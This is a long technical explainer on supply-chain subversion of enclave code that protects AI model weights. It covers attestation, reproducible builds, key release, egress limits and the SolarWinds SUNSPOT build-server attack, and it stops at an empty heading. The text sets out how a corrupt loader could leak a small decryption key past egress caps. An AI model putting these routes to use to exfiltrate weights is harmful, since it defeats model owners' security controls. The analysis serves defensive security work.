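# Compiler, dependency and toolchain subversion of attested enclave code

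## What attestation proves about enclave code

An enclave is a program or virtual machine whose memory the processor shields from the machine's owner and operating system. Many papers call it a trusted execution environment, or TEE. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) sorts enclaves by how much they isolate: Intel's SGX shields a single running program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP shield a whole virtual machine, which is a complete computer simulated in software. Both kinds let someone run a program on another party's computer and keep the program's data secret from that computer's owner.

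AI companies can use this to protect their models. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. But a computer must hold the weights unencrypted in its memory to run the model. *RFC 9334*, an attestation architecture by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, published by the internet standards body IETF, describes a nearly identical case. A manufacturer ships a model to customers in encrypted form, and a server releases the decryption key only after a protected environment on the customer's device has proved what it is running.

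The secrecy of the weights then depends on the code inside the enclave, which has to decrypt them to do its job and so could also leak them. A weight leak occurs when enclave code lets the weights, or the key that decrypts them, reach someone unauthorised.

### From start-up to key

The untrusted machine that hosts the enclave first loads the enclave's image, a file that holds the program and whatever it needs to run. During loading, the hardware computes a measurement, a hash of the code and data in the enclave at start. A hash function turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length, and changing one byte of the file gives a completely different number. According to *Cryptographic attestation*, AWS's documentation for its enclaves, the build command prints three hashes of 96 hexadecimal digits each, one for the image file, one for the operating system kernel and start-up files, and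 one for the application. The developers therefore know the measurement before the enclave runs and can pass it to whoever keeps the key.

Once the enclave is running, it creates a new public and private key pair and requests remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement that an enclave with a given measurement is running. On AWS, the hypervisor (the software layer that runs the virtual machines) produces the statement. The statement also includes the enclave's new public key. The key server may first send a random number for the enclave to include in the statement, so that nobody can replay one from an earlier run.

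The next step is key release, in which a key server gives a decryption key to an enclave whose measurement is on its approved list. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes the exchange. The enclave opens an encrypted connection to the key server and sends its signed statement. The server verifies the statement, encrypts the weight key with the public key inside it, and sends the result back. The host carries these messages but cannot read the weight key, because the enclave's private key never leaves the enclave. The approved list can be a single entry. For example, an AWS key policy can permit decryption only when the image hash in the signed statement equals the hash in the policy.

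Attestation works well against a dishonest host. If the operator loads a doctored image, the measurement changes and the operator gets no key. Starting the genuine image in AWS's debug mode, which would let an observer watch the program run, produces an attestation statement whose measurements are all zeros.

A measurement identifies a program but is not evidence that the program is safe. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, traces this point back to work by Sadeghi and Stüble in 2004. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) lists what a verifier can learn from attestation: that the enclave comes from the expected manufacturer and runs the expected program, whether anyone has manipulated the software, and something about its configuration. None of these reveals a backdoor inside the expected program. If the program on the approved list is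 corrupt, the attacker's code receives the key even though every component works as designed, because the hardware signs a true statement about the program and the key server finds a match.

### One program from source to key

Suppose a team writes a small loader, a program that fetches the encrypted weights, obtains the key, decrypts the weights and runs the model on users' prompts. The weights are not in the loader's image, so one loader with one measurement can serve many models. The team reviews the source code. A build server compiles it with outside libraries, a packaging tool wraps the result in an image, and somebody copies the measurement to the key server's approved list.

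A little notation helps here. Let S be the source code, D the dependencies (outside code that the loader includes or needs in order to be built) and T the toolchain (the compiler, linker and other tools that turn source code into a finished program). Then

P = build(S, D, T)  and  m = H(P),

where P is the image, H the hash function and m the measurement. The key server releases the key only if m is on the approved list.

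If an attacker corrupts S, D or T, the build gives a different image P′ with a different measurement m′. The key server still accepts P′, because the team has never seen m. The team ran one build, got m′, and put m′ on the list.

The first link is the source. Anyone allowed to commit code to the loader's repository, or an intruder who controls a developer's workstation, can attempt a harmful change. If the reviewers accept it, the measurement belongs to a leaking program that matches its source. An attacker might instead alter the source between review and build. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, part of an industry specification for protecting software from source to user, lists this separately as building from modified source. The approved measurement then belongs to code that no reviewer has read, and no one can tell this from the measurement alone.

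Even a small loader may depend on a base set of operating system files, a language interpreter and several precompiled libraries, all of which end up inside the enclave with it. Their maintainers can change them, and so can anyone who takes over a maintainer's account or the server that distributes the files. Version 1.0 of SLSA's list puts compromised dependencies out of scope, but it suggests that teams pin the dependencies needed for a build, preferably by hash, so that the build accepts only that exact copy. Pinning prevents a later substitution but doesn't help if the pinned copy was already bad.

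The build server and its toolchain are the next point of attack. In *Kettle*, which describes a system for producing evidence about builds, Arko and Asad (2026) point out that a compromised build machine can inject code during compilation while the source repository stays clean. An administrator with enough privileges can get the same result by altering the tools or the stored copies of dependencies. Here too, the approved measurement is computed from the corrupted build, so the enclave passes the key server's check.

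Pattern Labs and Anthropic count three steps in many enclave builds: compiling the program, assembling a container image (the program bundled with the files it needs), and packaging that as an enclave image. A corrupt tool in any of these steps can alter the final file, including in packaging, which developers tend to overlook because they think of the build as ending with the compiler. Someone with access to the storage that holds the finished image can also alter it. If they swap the image before the team records its measurement, the attacker's measurement goes on the list of approved measurements. If they swap it afterwards, the enclave starts with a measurement that is not on the list and gets no key.

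The measurement reveals changes made to the image after approval but not changes made before it. However, as Imamura explains, a launch measurement covers only the enclave's initial state. If the loader reads in more code while it runs, the launch measurement stays the same whatever that code does, so defenders also need a record of the files the enclave opens. Some hardware supports this. According to Wilde and colleagues, Intel's TDX has five measurement registers, four of which can change at runtime.

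An attacker who can edit the list of approved measurements doesn't need to corrupt a compiler, because they can add the measurement of any program that leaks data. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the whole process loses its integrity if an attacker can modify the values that the verifier compares against. Pattern Labs and Anthropic make the same point about key servers, where anyone who may edit the access policy can technically decrypt the weights. SLSA's listed remedy is to require some form of authorisation for each such change, such as review by two people. A team can also approve a signing certificate instead of an image hash. AWS offers this for flexibility, since the policy stays valid when the image changes, but the policy then accepts any image that the holder of the signing key signs.

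The key server's control ends at the last step, when it releases the key. The weights are then unencrypted inside the enclave, and only the loader's code and any limits the surrounding network imposes determine where they go next.

### Matching a hash to source code

The team had m′ but nothing to compare it with. It wanted source-to-binary correspondence, the property that a finished program comes from its claimed source code, with nothing added.

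Nobody can tell from the measurement alone whether enclave code was built from the reviewed source. The measurement is a hash, and nobody can work back from a hash to the program. If two hashes differ, they also don't show whether the programs differ by a date stamp or by a backdoor. Someone has to rebuild the program from the reviewed source, hash it, and check whether the result matches the measurement.

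This works only if honest builds always produce identical output. According to *Definitions*, the standard reference from the Reproducible Builds project, a build is reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can make bit-for-bit identical copies of the output. The build environment usually includes the dependencies, their versions and configuration settings. Wilde and colleagues also mention a weaker notion, under which two builds need only behave identically. That is not enough for attestation, because two programs that differ in one byte have unrelated hashes even if they behave alike. Many ordinary builds fail the strict test for mundane reasons, such as a compiler that writes the current time into its output.

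What the developers publish determines who can rebuild the program. If the source is open and the build reproducible, as Imamura notes, a verifier can derive the expected measurement independently. If only the finished program is public, the verifier can hash it and confirm that it is the one in the enclave, but can't tell what source it came from. If both are secret, the verifier has to accept the developer's value for the expected measurement. A company that keeps its enclave code closed therefore leaves the rebuild to its own staff, any of whom may be the attacker.

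*Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025) describes a key service that links source code to the program running in each server's enclave. Its developers publish the source for review and use a reproducible build, so outsiders can confirm that the program matches it. They publish the hashes of valid programs through a blockchain contract, which leaves a lasting public record, and each server's enclave measures its program for comparison with that record. The paper also warns about enclave applications in general that, on existing platforms, developers can update a deployed application from a benign version to a malicious one, a weakness that no single check of this kind removes.

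In the notation above, an honest rebuilder who obtains m but sees m′ on the list knows that something happened on the build server. But the rebuilder starts from the same S and D as the original builder, so a harmful line in the source or in a pinned library will appear in both copies and the hashes will agree. The hashes will also agree if both builders downloaded the same corrupted T. This makes room for a trusting-trust attack, in which a corrupted build tool adds hidden code to its output, even to new copies of itself built from clean source. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) notes that reproducibility confirms that a program is deterministic but leaves open whether its build environment is honest. The build can also run inside an enclave that signs a statement linking source to output. Arko and Asad, who built such a system,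 write that this kind of evidence does not establish the software's intent.

In *Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues consider a user who trusts no one. This user downloads all the source code, dependencies and build tools, reviews them for backdoors, recompiles the service, and checks that the hash matches. The paper concludes that this is impossible. Reviewers still find critical flaws in code many years after its release, so a clean review is weak evidence that nothing is there. Cloud services also change often, commonly every week and sometimes in a hurry to fix a security hole, so users cannot delay each release until they have reviewed it.

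One alternative is a public ledger that records every version of the code, so that auditors can later trace a bad version to the party that endorsed it. The threat of exposure may be enough of a deterrent for a chat service that wants to reassure its users. It is much weaker protection for model weights, because a thief needs to copy them only once and a later audit can't undo the theft.

### Two attackers

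Enclave designers mostly saw the host as the adversary, meaning a cloud operator or an intruder with full control of the operator's machines. Imamura's paper instead treats the developer as the adversary, who may present any code and any expected measurements. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues expect compromised software inside the enclave to be a more common problem than corrupt hardware, and name Trojan code (a harmful program disguised as a useful one) among the usual causes. This is a forecast, not a count of incidents, but they give a good reason for it, which is the size and variety of the software that now runs in enclaves.

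An insider who writes or builds the enclave code can make an approved program leak model weights without touching the machine that runs it. The insider may be a developer of the loader or an engineer who runs the build server, acting alone or for somebody who recruited them. An outsider who steals such a person's account has the same powers. Depending on the job, an insider has access to the source, the toolchain or the approved list, and knows what colleagues look at during review.

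A patient outsider has no position at the AI company. Over months or years, this attacker earns a trusted role in another project that supplies a library or tool the enclave build depends on, then misuses that role. The outsider cannot edit the loader or the approved list, but the harmful change goes through review in the other project, where nobody has a reason to think about model weights, and then reaches the AI company as a routine update. A rule that two people must approve every change to the loader's source seriously hinders the insider, but it does not slow the outsider unless someone on the team also reads the new version of the library.

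## Anthropic and Pattern Labs' design for an enclave that runs a secret model

A whitepaper that Pattern Labs and Anthropic published in June 2025 describes the kind of program that both attackers would want to corrupt. Its reference design for running a secret model on someone else's computers involves three parties: the model owner, who has the weights; the data owner, usually a customer, who sends prompts and wants to keep them private; and the service provider, who owns the machines. None of them wants to rely on the others, but inference (running a trained model on new input) needs the weights and the prompts unencrypted in the same place. Methods that compute on encrypted data are not yet practical for models of this size. The design therefore puts the weights and prompts inside an enclave, where the program can read both.

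### The loader and its tunnel

The enclave program does the same work as the small loader in the earlier example. Its only connection to the outside is a tunnel to the host. Ordinary programs on the host start the enclave and relay its messages to the users, the key server and the storage that holds the encrypted weights.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the loader to be generic, with no secrets and nothing specific to one model. The enclave image is not secret, so anyone with a copy could take it apart and find a key hidden inside. A generic loader may also need few changes, and a team that ships two versions a year can review each one far more carefully than a team that ships every week. But a corrupt version of a generic loader can receive the key to every model it serves.

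The whitepaper says the loader must do nothing with the weights except what inference absolutely requires. Programmers have to follow this rule themselves, because the hardware does not enforce it.

How much code falls under the rule depends partly on the hardware. Large models run on accelerators, chips such as GPUs that speed up a neural network's arithmetic. Some accelerators have enclave features and can decrypt the weights themselves, in which case the programs on the main processor only pass along data they can't read. In other arrangements, an enclave on the main processor decrypts the weights and then encrypts them again for the accelerator. If the enclave is a whole virtual machine, it also contains that machine's operating system and services. Each additional program that handles unencrypted weights could leak them if its build were corrupted.

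### The key server

The design commonly uses two keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a second key, which stays in the key server, encrypts the data key. During key release, the enclave sends the encrypted data key to the server, which decrypts it and returns the decrypted key. The loader therefore holds the data key itself, not just permission to use it.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key server. The most convenient is the cloud provider's own key service, which may already support attestation, but an attacker who takes over the model owner's cloud administrator account can edit its key policy. The model owner can instead run a key server on its own machine. That removes the risk of an edited cloud policy, but the owner then has to write secure key-handling software, check attestation statements correctly and protect a connection that may cross the internet.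 The key server can also run inside the inference enclave and generate the key there, so the key never leaves the enclave. This is hard on some current virtual-machine enclaves because they have no persistent storage for the key.

All three placements protect the key from people outside the enclave. If the approved loader is corrupt, the choice of placement makes little difference, because the loader always either receives the data key or runs in the same enclave as the key.

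### Building the loader

An attacker who can't get past the key server can try to compromise the program that the server approves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the build environment "a lucrative target for supply-chain attacks", because whoever controls it has easier access to the enclave where the weights are unencrypted. An attacker can compromise the build machine, tamper with its tools during setup, or infect the snapshot used to create fresh build machines. A team that wipes its build machine after every release and restores it from an infected snapshot reinstalls the malware each time.

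Even a clean build machine isn't enough when the parties distrust each other. If the model owner builds the loader, the customer can't tell whether the owner added a function that reveals prompts. If the service provider builds it, the owner has the same worry about the weights. The whitepaper proposes that all parties have access to the source for audit and then establish source-to-binary correspondence, which it calls binary assurance. It describes three ways to do this.

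A reproducible build lets the other parties rebuild the loader and compare the results. Every step has to be reproducible, including building the container image and packaging the enclave. Researchers have since measured how often the builds of published enclaves are reproducible.

If the build isn't reproducible, an analyst can examine the finished program with binary analysis tools. The whitepaper's example is BinDiff, which shows where two compiled programs differ. This takes skill and is less clear-cut than comparing hashes, because the analyst has to judge whether each difference is harmless. One wrong judgement can be enough to let an attacker's change through.

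The parties can also adopt a loader that somebody else has already built and checked, such as an open-source project. The same check is still needed, but the project or its community does it by rebuilding or analysing the program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic caution that assurances from an open-source community must be legitimate and verifiable. A popular program would not qualify if everyone only assumed that someone else had rebuilt it.

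The whitepaper also advises teams to minimize outside content in the image by starting from an empty base image, adding only the libraries the loader needs, removing anything unnecessary and auditing the rest. For a program that runs large models, that may still leave a lot of code to audit. The whitepaper names PyTorch and TensorFlow, two very large machine-learning libraries, among the software whose flaws would endanger the enclave.

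The team also has to vet the compiler, the container builder and the other build tools. As an example, Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 talk by Aumasson and Merino on Intel SGX enclaves, given at the Black Hat security conference. The speakers showed that developers downloaded enclave build utilities from the vendor's website over unencrypted HTTP, so anyone with enough access to the network could have put malware into the tools. The talk demonstrated a weakness, not an actual attack. An encrypted download would have fixed it, but would not have protected developers from a corrupt copy on the vendor's own server.

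### Audited code or agreed builds

How far a company should take these precautions depends on which attackers it needs to stop. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024), defines five security levels for AI companies. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are for models so dangerous that the company has to withstand state-backed thieves, up to the most capable nation-states. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary, RAND requires enclaves at both levels to have protection against physical attack. The key that encrypts the weights must originate and stay inside the enclave. The enclave's code must be "prespecified, audited, and signed", with an audit that ensures the code doesn't leak the weights and uses them directly only where the AI workload needs them.

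However, auditors usually read source code, while the signature covers the finished file, so a corrupted build server can still add a leak during the build. Other requirements in RAND's security levels partly cover this gap. SL4 requires all software to meet the third level of the SLSA specification, and SL5 limits suppliers, for example to in-house developers or an extremely reliable source.

The audit is also difficult, because an auditor must do more than search a loader for an obvious copy operation. In its rules for software that gives staff access to weights, RAND notes that code must meet far more extensive requirements to be hard to abuse than to avoid copying the weights directly.

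In 2024 RAND considered SL5 unachievable and the use of enclaves for model weights not yet ready for production, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes SL5 facilities that engineers could build today with proven technology. They would have strictly separated parts, data diodes (devices that let data travel in only one direction), mathematically verified protocols and fixed software. Fixed software gives an attacker few releases to corrupt, though a backdoor in the original release would stay for a long time. RAND recommends these facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects because their restrictions make them unsuitable for general use. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, an entry in a broader security guide, lists commercial products but sets no rule for auditing enclave code.

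The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from leading AI companies, has started to turn the top level into a detailed standard. The first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), allows only tested and signed code on systems with direct access to the weights, and bans interactive programming there. It calls a group of such systems a "Weight Enclave", meaning an isolated network inside one building, not memory that a processor shields. It also notes that testing each operation separately isn't enough, because operations that are harmless one at a time may leak data in combination.

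Commercial rules can be looser. *Trust & Threat Model*, part of NVIDIA's 2026 reference architecture for running models in enclaves, says the parties don't need unrestricted review of each other's source code. They can agree on signed files, measured builds, permitted network paths, logging rules, attestation evidence and a policy for releasing keys. NVIDIA adds that high-assurance deployments may still call for source review, a third-party audit or evidence from reproducible builds.

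This is a reasonable arrangement between companies. The model provider has the most to lose from a weight leak, and in NVIDIA's architecture it also owns the serving code and the image and defines the approved measurements. But the provider's own staff can then write the program, build it and choose which measurement to approve without any outside check, so only the provider's internal controls stand in an insider's way. NVIDIA acknowledges that the architecture does not protect against a malicious image from the model provider, vulnerable inference code, or a compromised administrator of attestation or key release.

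### What a leak has to carry out

Suppose that a corrupt loader does get onto the approved list. Its author still has to get something out, either the weights or the data key, and these differ enormously in size. RAND estimated that frontier models' weights reach terabytes. A 256-bit key, the minimum strength RAND sets from its second level up, has 32 bytes. At a steady rate r, a file of size s takes

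t = s / r

to send. One terabyte is 10¹² bytes, so at 1 MB/s, or 10⁶ bytes per second, the weights take 10⁶ seconds.

| Outgoing rate | 1 TB of weights | 32-byte key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MB/s | 11.6 days | 0.03 milliseconds |
| 100 kB/s | 116 days | 0.3 milliseconds |
| 10 kB/s | 3.2 years | 3.2 milliseconds |

An egress limit caps how much data may leave the machines that hold model weights. At 10 kB/s, stealing a one-terabyte model would take so long that newer models would probably have overtaken it. The limit doesn't usefully protect the key, which is only 32 bytes. To make stealing it take a year, the limit would have to be about one byte every eleven days, and no service can answer prompts at that rate.

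The key is useless without the ciphertext, meaning the encrypted weights, but the ciphertext may be much easier to get. Pattern Labs and Anthropic allow the owner to keep it in ordinary cloud storage, which is less secure than the enclave, because nobody can read it without the key. Their threat model assumes that an attacker may control that storage. An attacker could therefore copy the ciphertext over a fast connection a year in advance, and would then need to get only the 32-byte key out of the enclave.

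### Limits on outgoing data

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* made an early case for using the size of the weights as a defence. A company might be able to cap total uploads so tightly that an attacker could not take the weights even after completely compromising the inference servers, while still letting the servers answer customers. The cap is relatively simple to enforce because a network device only has to count bytes.

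The experts whom RAND interviewed for its 2024 report disagreed sharply about rate limits. Some called them incredibly useful and saw no significant burden on legitimate use, while others considered them ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate use. Whether a limit is practical depends partly on how much data a company has to send. A language model writes in tokens, which are pieces of words. If a token takes about four bytes, a cap of 10 kB/s allows roughly 2,500 tokens a second. That might be enough for a small internal research tool, but it is far too little for a popular chat service. The cap also has to apply to all the machines combined, because a hundred machines capped at 10 kB/s each can send 1 MB/s in total.

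Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) announced "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls around the systems that hold the company's model weights, but gave no figure for the limit. The controls rely partly on detection, because unusual traffic can reveal a theft in progress, which security systems can then block. Anthropic expected to lower the limit over time until a thief would find it very difficult to finish unnoticed, and thought it might eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection. In the accompanying announcement, the company said that, as a side benefit, the work had forced it to understand how data left its internal systems.

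The same report describes controls on code, including extra reviews for some changes, cryptographically signed commits and a build pipeline that verifies signatures. But Anthropic put sophisticated insiders out of scope, defining them as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. An engineer who only writes or builds enclave code might not have such access, and so might count as a basic insider, even though the program can access the weights.

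Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap, so that it holds even if nobody notices the theft. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media. To stay under the cap, they suggest trimming outputs, for example by removing a model's written reasoning and sending only its answer. Their 2026 draft does not set the thresholds, which would depend on the size of the model and the expected attackers. They state that the method assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, but a key is too small for that assumption to hold.

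The usefulness of an egress limit also depends on who enforces it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that an attacker may control the host and its network, and such an attacker could remove the limit. In NVIDIA's architecture, the customer sets the policy for outgoing data and a platform operator runs the network, and the model provider trusts neither with unencrypted weights. An egress limit is therefore most useful to a model owner who runs the data centre and fears a corrupt loader, and much less useful when the model runs on a customer's premises.

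### Protecting the key and the stored ciphertext

A cap on traffic can't stop a key from leaking, so defenders have to make a leaked key less useful. One way is to guard the ciphertext almost as carefully as the weights, with an egress limit on the storage as well as on the inference machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks, in which a thief keeps stolen ciphertext until a way to decrypt it appears. Their examples are a later breach of the key server, advances in code-breaking and quantum computers, but a corrupted update of the loader could also let the thief decrypt it. They also advise owners to destroy unencrypted copies left over from training, since a thief who finds one needs neither the key nor the enclave.

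Changing the data key helps if it happens between the theft of the ciphertext and the theft of the key. Suppose someone copies the ciphertext in March. In June the owner encrypts the weights with a new data key and destroys the old one, and in September a corrupt loader gets onto the approved list. The loader can leak only the new key, which doesn't open the March copy. If both thefts happen while the same key is in use, changing it afterwards doesn't help. Replacing only the key server's own key doesn't help either, because the same data key still opens the ciphertext. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend against protecting too many copies of a model with one key, so that a single compromise exposes less.

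They also want the key server to log every use of the key. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the server offline until an enclave needs to load the weights. These measures can expose or prevent requests at unexpected times. Both are weaker against a corrupt loader on the approved list, because its request arrives when the operators expect it and looks like any other. The log can still show afterwards which keys that version of the loader received.

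Once a team finds a flaw in a version of the loader, it has to remove that version's measurement from the approved list. Otherwise an attacker can start the old enclave again and use the flaw to reach the key, which the whitepaper calls a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. A version with a backdoor also has to come off the list, although removing it does not protect any key it has already leaked.

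A stronger defence would be never to give the loader a key it can copy. Thiergart and colleagues require accelerators to keep their keys in a dedicated secure component that the host can't reach, but this doesn't necessarily protect the keys from the loader. RAND recommends developing a device that, like a hardware security module, uses keys on request without revealing them, but has an interface made for machine learning. If such a device decrypted the weights and kept the key to itself, corrupt code would have to send out the weights themselves, and an egress limit would again slow the theft.

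## The SolarWinds attack on a build server

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a program that monitors and manages computer networks. In 2020 it sent customers Orion updates that contained a backdoor. The source code in its repository was clean, but intruders had broken into the build server and changed the program there. Arko and Asad describe this kind of attack in general terms. In this case it hit a product with thousands of users. The US government later identified the intruders as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal auditor.

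### How SUNSPOT altered the build

The intruders put an implant known as SUNSPOT on the build server. CrowdStrike, one of the security companies that helped SolarWinds investigate, describes how it worked in *SUNSPOT*. The implant waited until the server began to build Orion, then replaced one source file with a version that contained the backdoor. When the build finished, it restored the original file, so anyone who later looked at the server's copy of the source would not have seen the code that had been compiled. The backdoor, known as SUNBURST, gave the intruders a way into the networks of customers who ran Orion.

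CrowdStrike also found several safeguards in SUNSPOT that kept builds from failing. A failed build would have sent developers looking for the cause, and they might have found the implant.

In the notation used earlier, SolarWinds shipped build(S′, D, T) while believing it was shipping build(S, D, T). S′ differed from S in one file and existed only during the build.

### From first access to discovery

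SolarWinds doesn't know exactly when or how the intruders got in. Its *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, from January 2021, dated the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019. By May 2021 SolarWinds had evidence that the intruders had been in its development environment and internal systems, including email, for at least nine months before October 2019. That agrees with GAO's report, which puts the start of the breach as early as January 2019.

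The intruders used this time to study the company, and moved files that SolarWinds believes contained source code. In October 2019 they tested whether they could insert code into an Orion release. SUNSPOT carries a build date of 20 February 2020, and SolarWinds dates the insertion of the backdoor from that day. The company released the affected updates between March and June 2020, and in June the intruders removed their code from its environment.

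The security company FireEye detected intruders in its own systems in November 2020 and later told SolarWinds that Orion had been compromised, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021). SolarWinds learned of the attack on 12 December, almost two years after the first known access and about nine months after the first malicious update.

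Far more customers received the backdoor than the intruders broke into. Paganini (2020), in *SolarWinds confirms 18,000 customers may have been impacted*, quotes a filing in which SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers may have installed it. That figure is an upper limit, because SolarWinds based it on downloads and some customers never installed what they downloaded. Others ran Orion on servers without internet access, where the backdoor couldn't contact the intruders.

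Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser, said in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor* (2021) that the intruders had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. SolarWinds later used a sample of internet address lookups, among other evidence, to estimate that they had compromised fewer than 100 customers in total. Either figure is well under 1% of the downloads, because the intruders used the backdoor on only a few valuable targets.

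### Why the usual checks passed

Code review had nothing to find. Reviewers read changes to the repository, and the intruders never changed the repository.

The vendor's signature didn't protect customers either. A signature on an update proves that the file comes from the vendor and hasn't been altered since it was signed. SolarWinds signed what its build server produced, including the backdoor, so the signature was valid. David A. Wheeler of the Linux Foundation adds in *Preventing Supply Chain Attacks like SolarWinds* (2021) that the usual advice to install the latest version didn't help, because the latest version was the corrupted one.

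Ordinary tests check whether a program does what its developers intended, and Orion still did. Such tests seldom reveal an extra function that nobody has thought to test for.

Even people who suspected Orion couldn't find the problem. SolarWinds later identified two customer support cases from 2020 that may have involved the backdoor. It had investigated the first with the customer and two outside security companies, without finding the cause. A US Justice Department team pointed SolarWinds to a specific file, but the company's engineers found no vulnerability in their code, according to *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply-Chain Hack Ever*, beSpacific's excerpt from a WIRED investigation. If the engineers checked the source in the repository, they saw a clean copy. Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025) note in *Attestable Builds* that only a forensic inspection of the build machines eventually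 revealed the change.

### Would an independent rebuild have caught it?

Wheeler knew of only one strong countermeasure to this kind of attack: having independent organisations rebuild the program from source and compare the results. He also recommended protecting build servers better, but doubted that this would have stopped these intruders.

If somebody had built Orion from the same repository source on a clean machine in March 2020, SUNSPOT would not have been there to swap the file. The result would have lacked the backdoor and had a different hash from the official release. That difference would have been a clear warning only if two clean builds normally had the same hash.

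Orion's builds probably weren't reproducible. Wheeler wrote in January 2021 that almost no software had reproducible builds. The file that SUNSPOT replaced was written for Microsoft's .NET platform, and when SolarWinds described its new build system later that year, support for fully deterministic .NET builds was still in progress.

The second machine also has to be one the intruders can't access. Rebuilding Orion on the same server would have triggered SUNSPOT again and produced the same backdoor. A separate server would have been little better if the same stolen password gave access to both, and these intruders had stolen credentials and spent months inside the company's network.

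Hugenroth and colleagues stress that reproducible builds give effective protection only when independent builders keep comparing their own builds with what the vendor distributes. Orion's customers couldn't do this because its source was closed. SolarWinds would have had to do it, or give the source to an outside rebuilder. The intruders' test run in October 2019 had already changed a release, so a routine comparison could have led SolarWinds to them four months before they inserted the backdoor. Hugenroth and colleagues believe that a build inside an enclave would also have exposed the attack.

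### The redesigned build system

SolarWinds changed its build process in stages. It introduced a check on the compiler's input with the Orion release of 25 January 2021, about six weeks after the attack was discovered. According to its 2022 white paper, *Setting the New Standard in Secure Software Development*, the company traced the compiled files back to their source files and compared the hashes of those source files with the hashes of the ones in the repository. This should catch a swapped source file even when the build isn't reproducible, but it depends on an accurate record of what the compiler read, which a corrupt compiler could falsify.

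The full redesign of the build system came into use during 2021. It creates build machines for a single task and then destroys them, so an intruder has no permanent machine to remain on. It signs a record of every build step and stores it in a database that is meant to be unalterable. It also builds each product twice, once in the developers' everyday environment and once in a validation environment that has no internet connection and that almost nobody can access, so staff can check whether the same source gave the same output in both. SolarWinds calls the result a "consensus-attested" build, but the term refers to the signed records and involves no enclave.

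The white paper emphasizes the risk from insiders. SolarWinds had more than 500 engineers and didn't want to rely on every one of them not to tamper with a build. It considered the commercial build services CircleCI and GitHub Actions but rejected them because developers define every build step in repository files, which a dishonest developer could edit to avoid a check. In the new system, developers control what they build but can't change how the company validates it.

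It is less clear how independent the parallel builds are. In May 2021 SolarWinds described three environments with separate credentials and changing build systems, so an intruder would have to repeat the attack on dissimilar machines. The white paper describes copies of one system, and only two of its three pipelines build the product, while the third runs security checks. A later SolarWinds information sheet says that no single person has access to all three build environments. If only two of them build the product, that rule alone would not stop one person from controlling both builds.

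Identical environments make it easier to get identical output, but the comparison will still pass if both environments install the same corrupt tool or library. SolarWinds checks libraries separately by taking them from its own server instead of directly from the internet, and by looking for code that has changed while the version number stayed the same.

Some products can't pass a strict comparison. SolarWinds' Database Performance Analyzer consists of Java files that are identical in every build, but customers receive it in a Microsoft installer that differs between builds. The company therefore compares the Java files and only records the installer's hash. It argues that this is enough because the Java files contain all the code that runs. But a compromised packaging tool could change the installer without causing a mismatch.

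There is little public evidence of how well the system works. SolarWinds says that internal and external teams test the environments by attacking them, but the white paper reports neither the test results nor how often honest builds fail to match. Caleb Queern of KPMG, which also helped with the investigation, said in SolarWinds' March 2021 webcast *Secure by Design* that he knew of very few large organisations that compared builds in this way. Cybersecurity Dive reported that he thought corrupting two environments would take an attacker "double the effort". This is an adviser's judgement, and it holds only if breaking into one environment doesn't help the attacker enter the other.

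### The same attack on an enclave

An implant like SUNSPOT on the server that builds the enclave's loader could swap one file of the reviewed source in the same way. The build server would then compute the measurement m′ from the altered image. Once somebody copied m′ to the approved list, the key server would release the key to the altered loader.

The approved list fails here for the same reason the signature failed for Orion. Both confirm that the company's build server produced a file, and the attack happened on that server. Comparing the running enclave's measurement with the one in the build log doesn't help, because both come from the altered image.

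A leaking loader could also be harder to notice than Orion's backdoor. FireEye found intruders who were active in its network, but a thief who already has the encrypted weights needs only the key from the loader and can then decrypt them on a machine the model owner can't observe. If discovery took nine months, as it did for Orion, the loader could have leaked every key it had received.

The model owner should therefore have a second machine build the loader from the reviewed source and compute its own measurement. Different people should run that machine, with different credentials, and nobody who controls either machine should be able to edit the list of approved measurements alone. Before any key is released, the team should compare the two measurements and approve them only if they match.

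SolarWinds' way of handling installers doesn't carry over well to enclaves, because the key server checks a hash of the whole image. Matching components aren't enough unless the packaging step is also reproducible.

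## Whether real enclaves can be rebuilt from their source

An independent rebuild exposes tampering on a build server only if honest builds of the same source match, and few enclave developers have made their builds reproducible. In September 2026, Wilde and colleagues published the first comprehensive study of enclave reproducibility. They examined 115 enclave deployments and reproduced the measurements of ten.

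### How the researchers tested 115 deployments

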